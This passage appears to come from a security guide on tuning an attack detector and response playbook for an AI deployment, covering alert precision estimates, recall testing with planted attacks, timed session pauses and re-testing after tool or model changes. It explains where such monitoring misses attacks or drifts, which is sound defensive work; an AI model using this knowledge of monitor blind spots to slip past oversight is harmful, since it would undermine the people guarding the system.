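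The company can estimate precision by reviewing a random sample of alerts. In two weeks, the 8% detector would produce about 1,090 alerts, and reviewing 100 of them would take 25 hours. If eight were real, the true precision would probably be between 4% and 15%. Precision in that range is high enough to justify automatic pauses but far too low to justify revoking a shared credential.

Stronger actions need more evidence when a rule's estimated precision is close to the threshold for taking them. If seven of a rule's last 20 alerts were real, its estimated precision is 35%, but the true figure could plausibly be between 18% and 57%. The company would need about 200 alerts with the same share of real ones to be reasonably sure that the precision exceeds 29%, which would take about 13 days at 16 alerts a day.

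Reviewing alerts doesn't reveal the attacks that the detector missed. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, an analyst who reads 1,000 unflagged requests will find fewer than one missed attack on average. The company can instead reuse the planted attacks from its detector tests, add some stolen-key cases, and count how many the playbook catches. If it catches 40 of 50, recall is probably between 67% and 89%. For each attack, the company should record how long the pause took to take effect and whether the dummy data had already left by then.

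Some tests should also pause a harmless session and time its restoration, because a pause counts as reversible only if staff can lift it quickly. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends discussing an attack scenario every quarter and practising containment and recovery in separate drills.

These results hold only for the model, tools and filters in place during the test. Adding a tool, for example, can lower precision overnight while the playbook keeps suspending accounts. After any such change, the company should switch the stronger actions to alert-only, replay the planted attacks and review the next 50 or so alerts before turning the actions back on. A supplier may also update a hosted model without notice, so it makes sense to replay the planted attacks every week.
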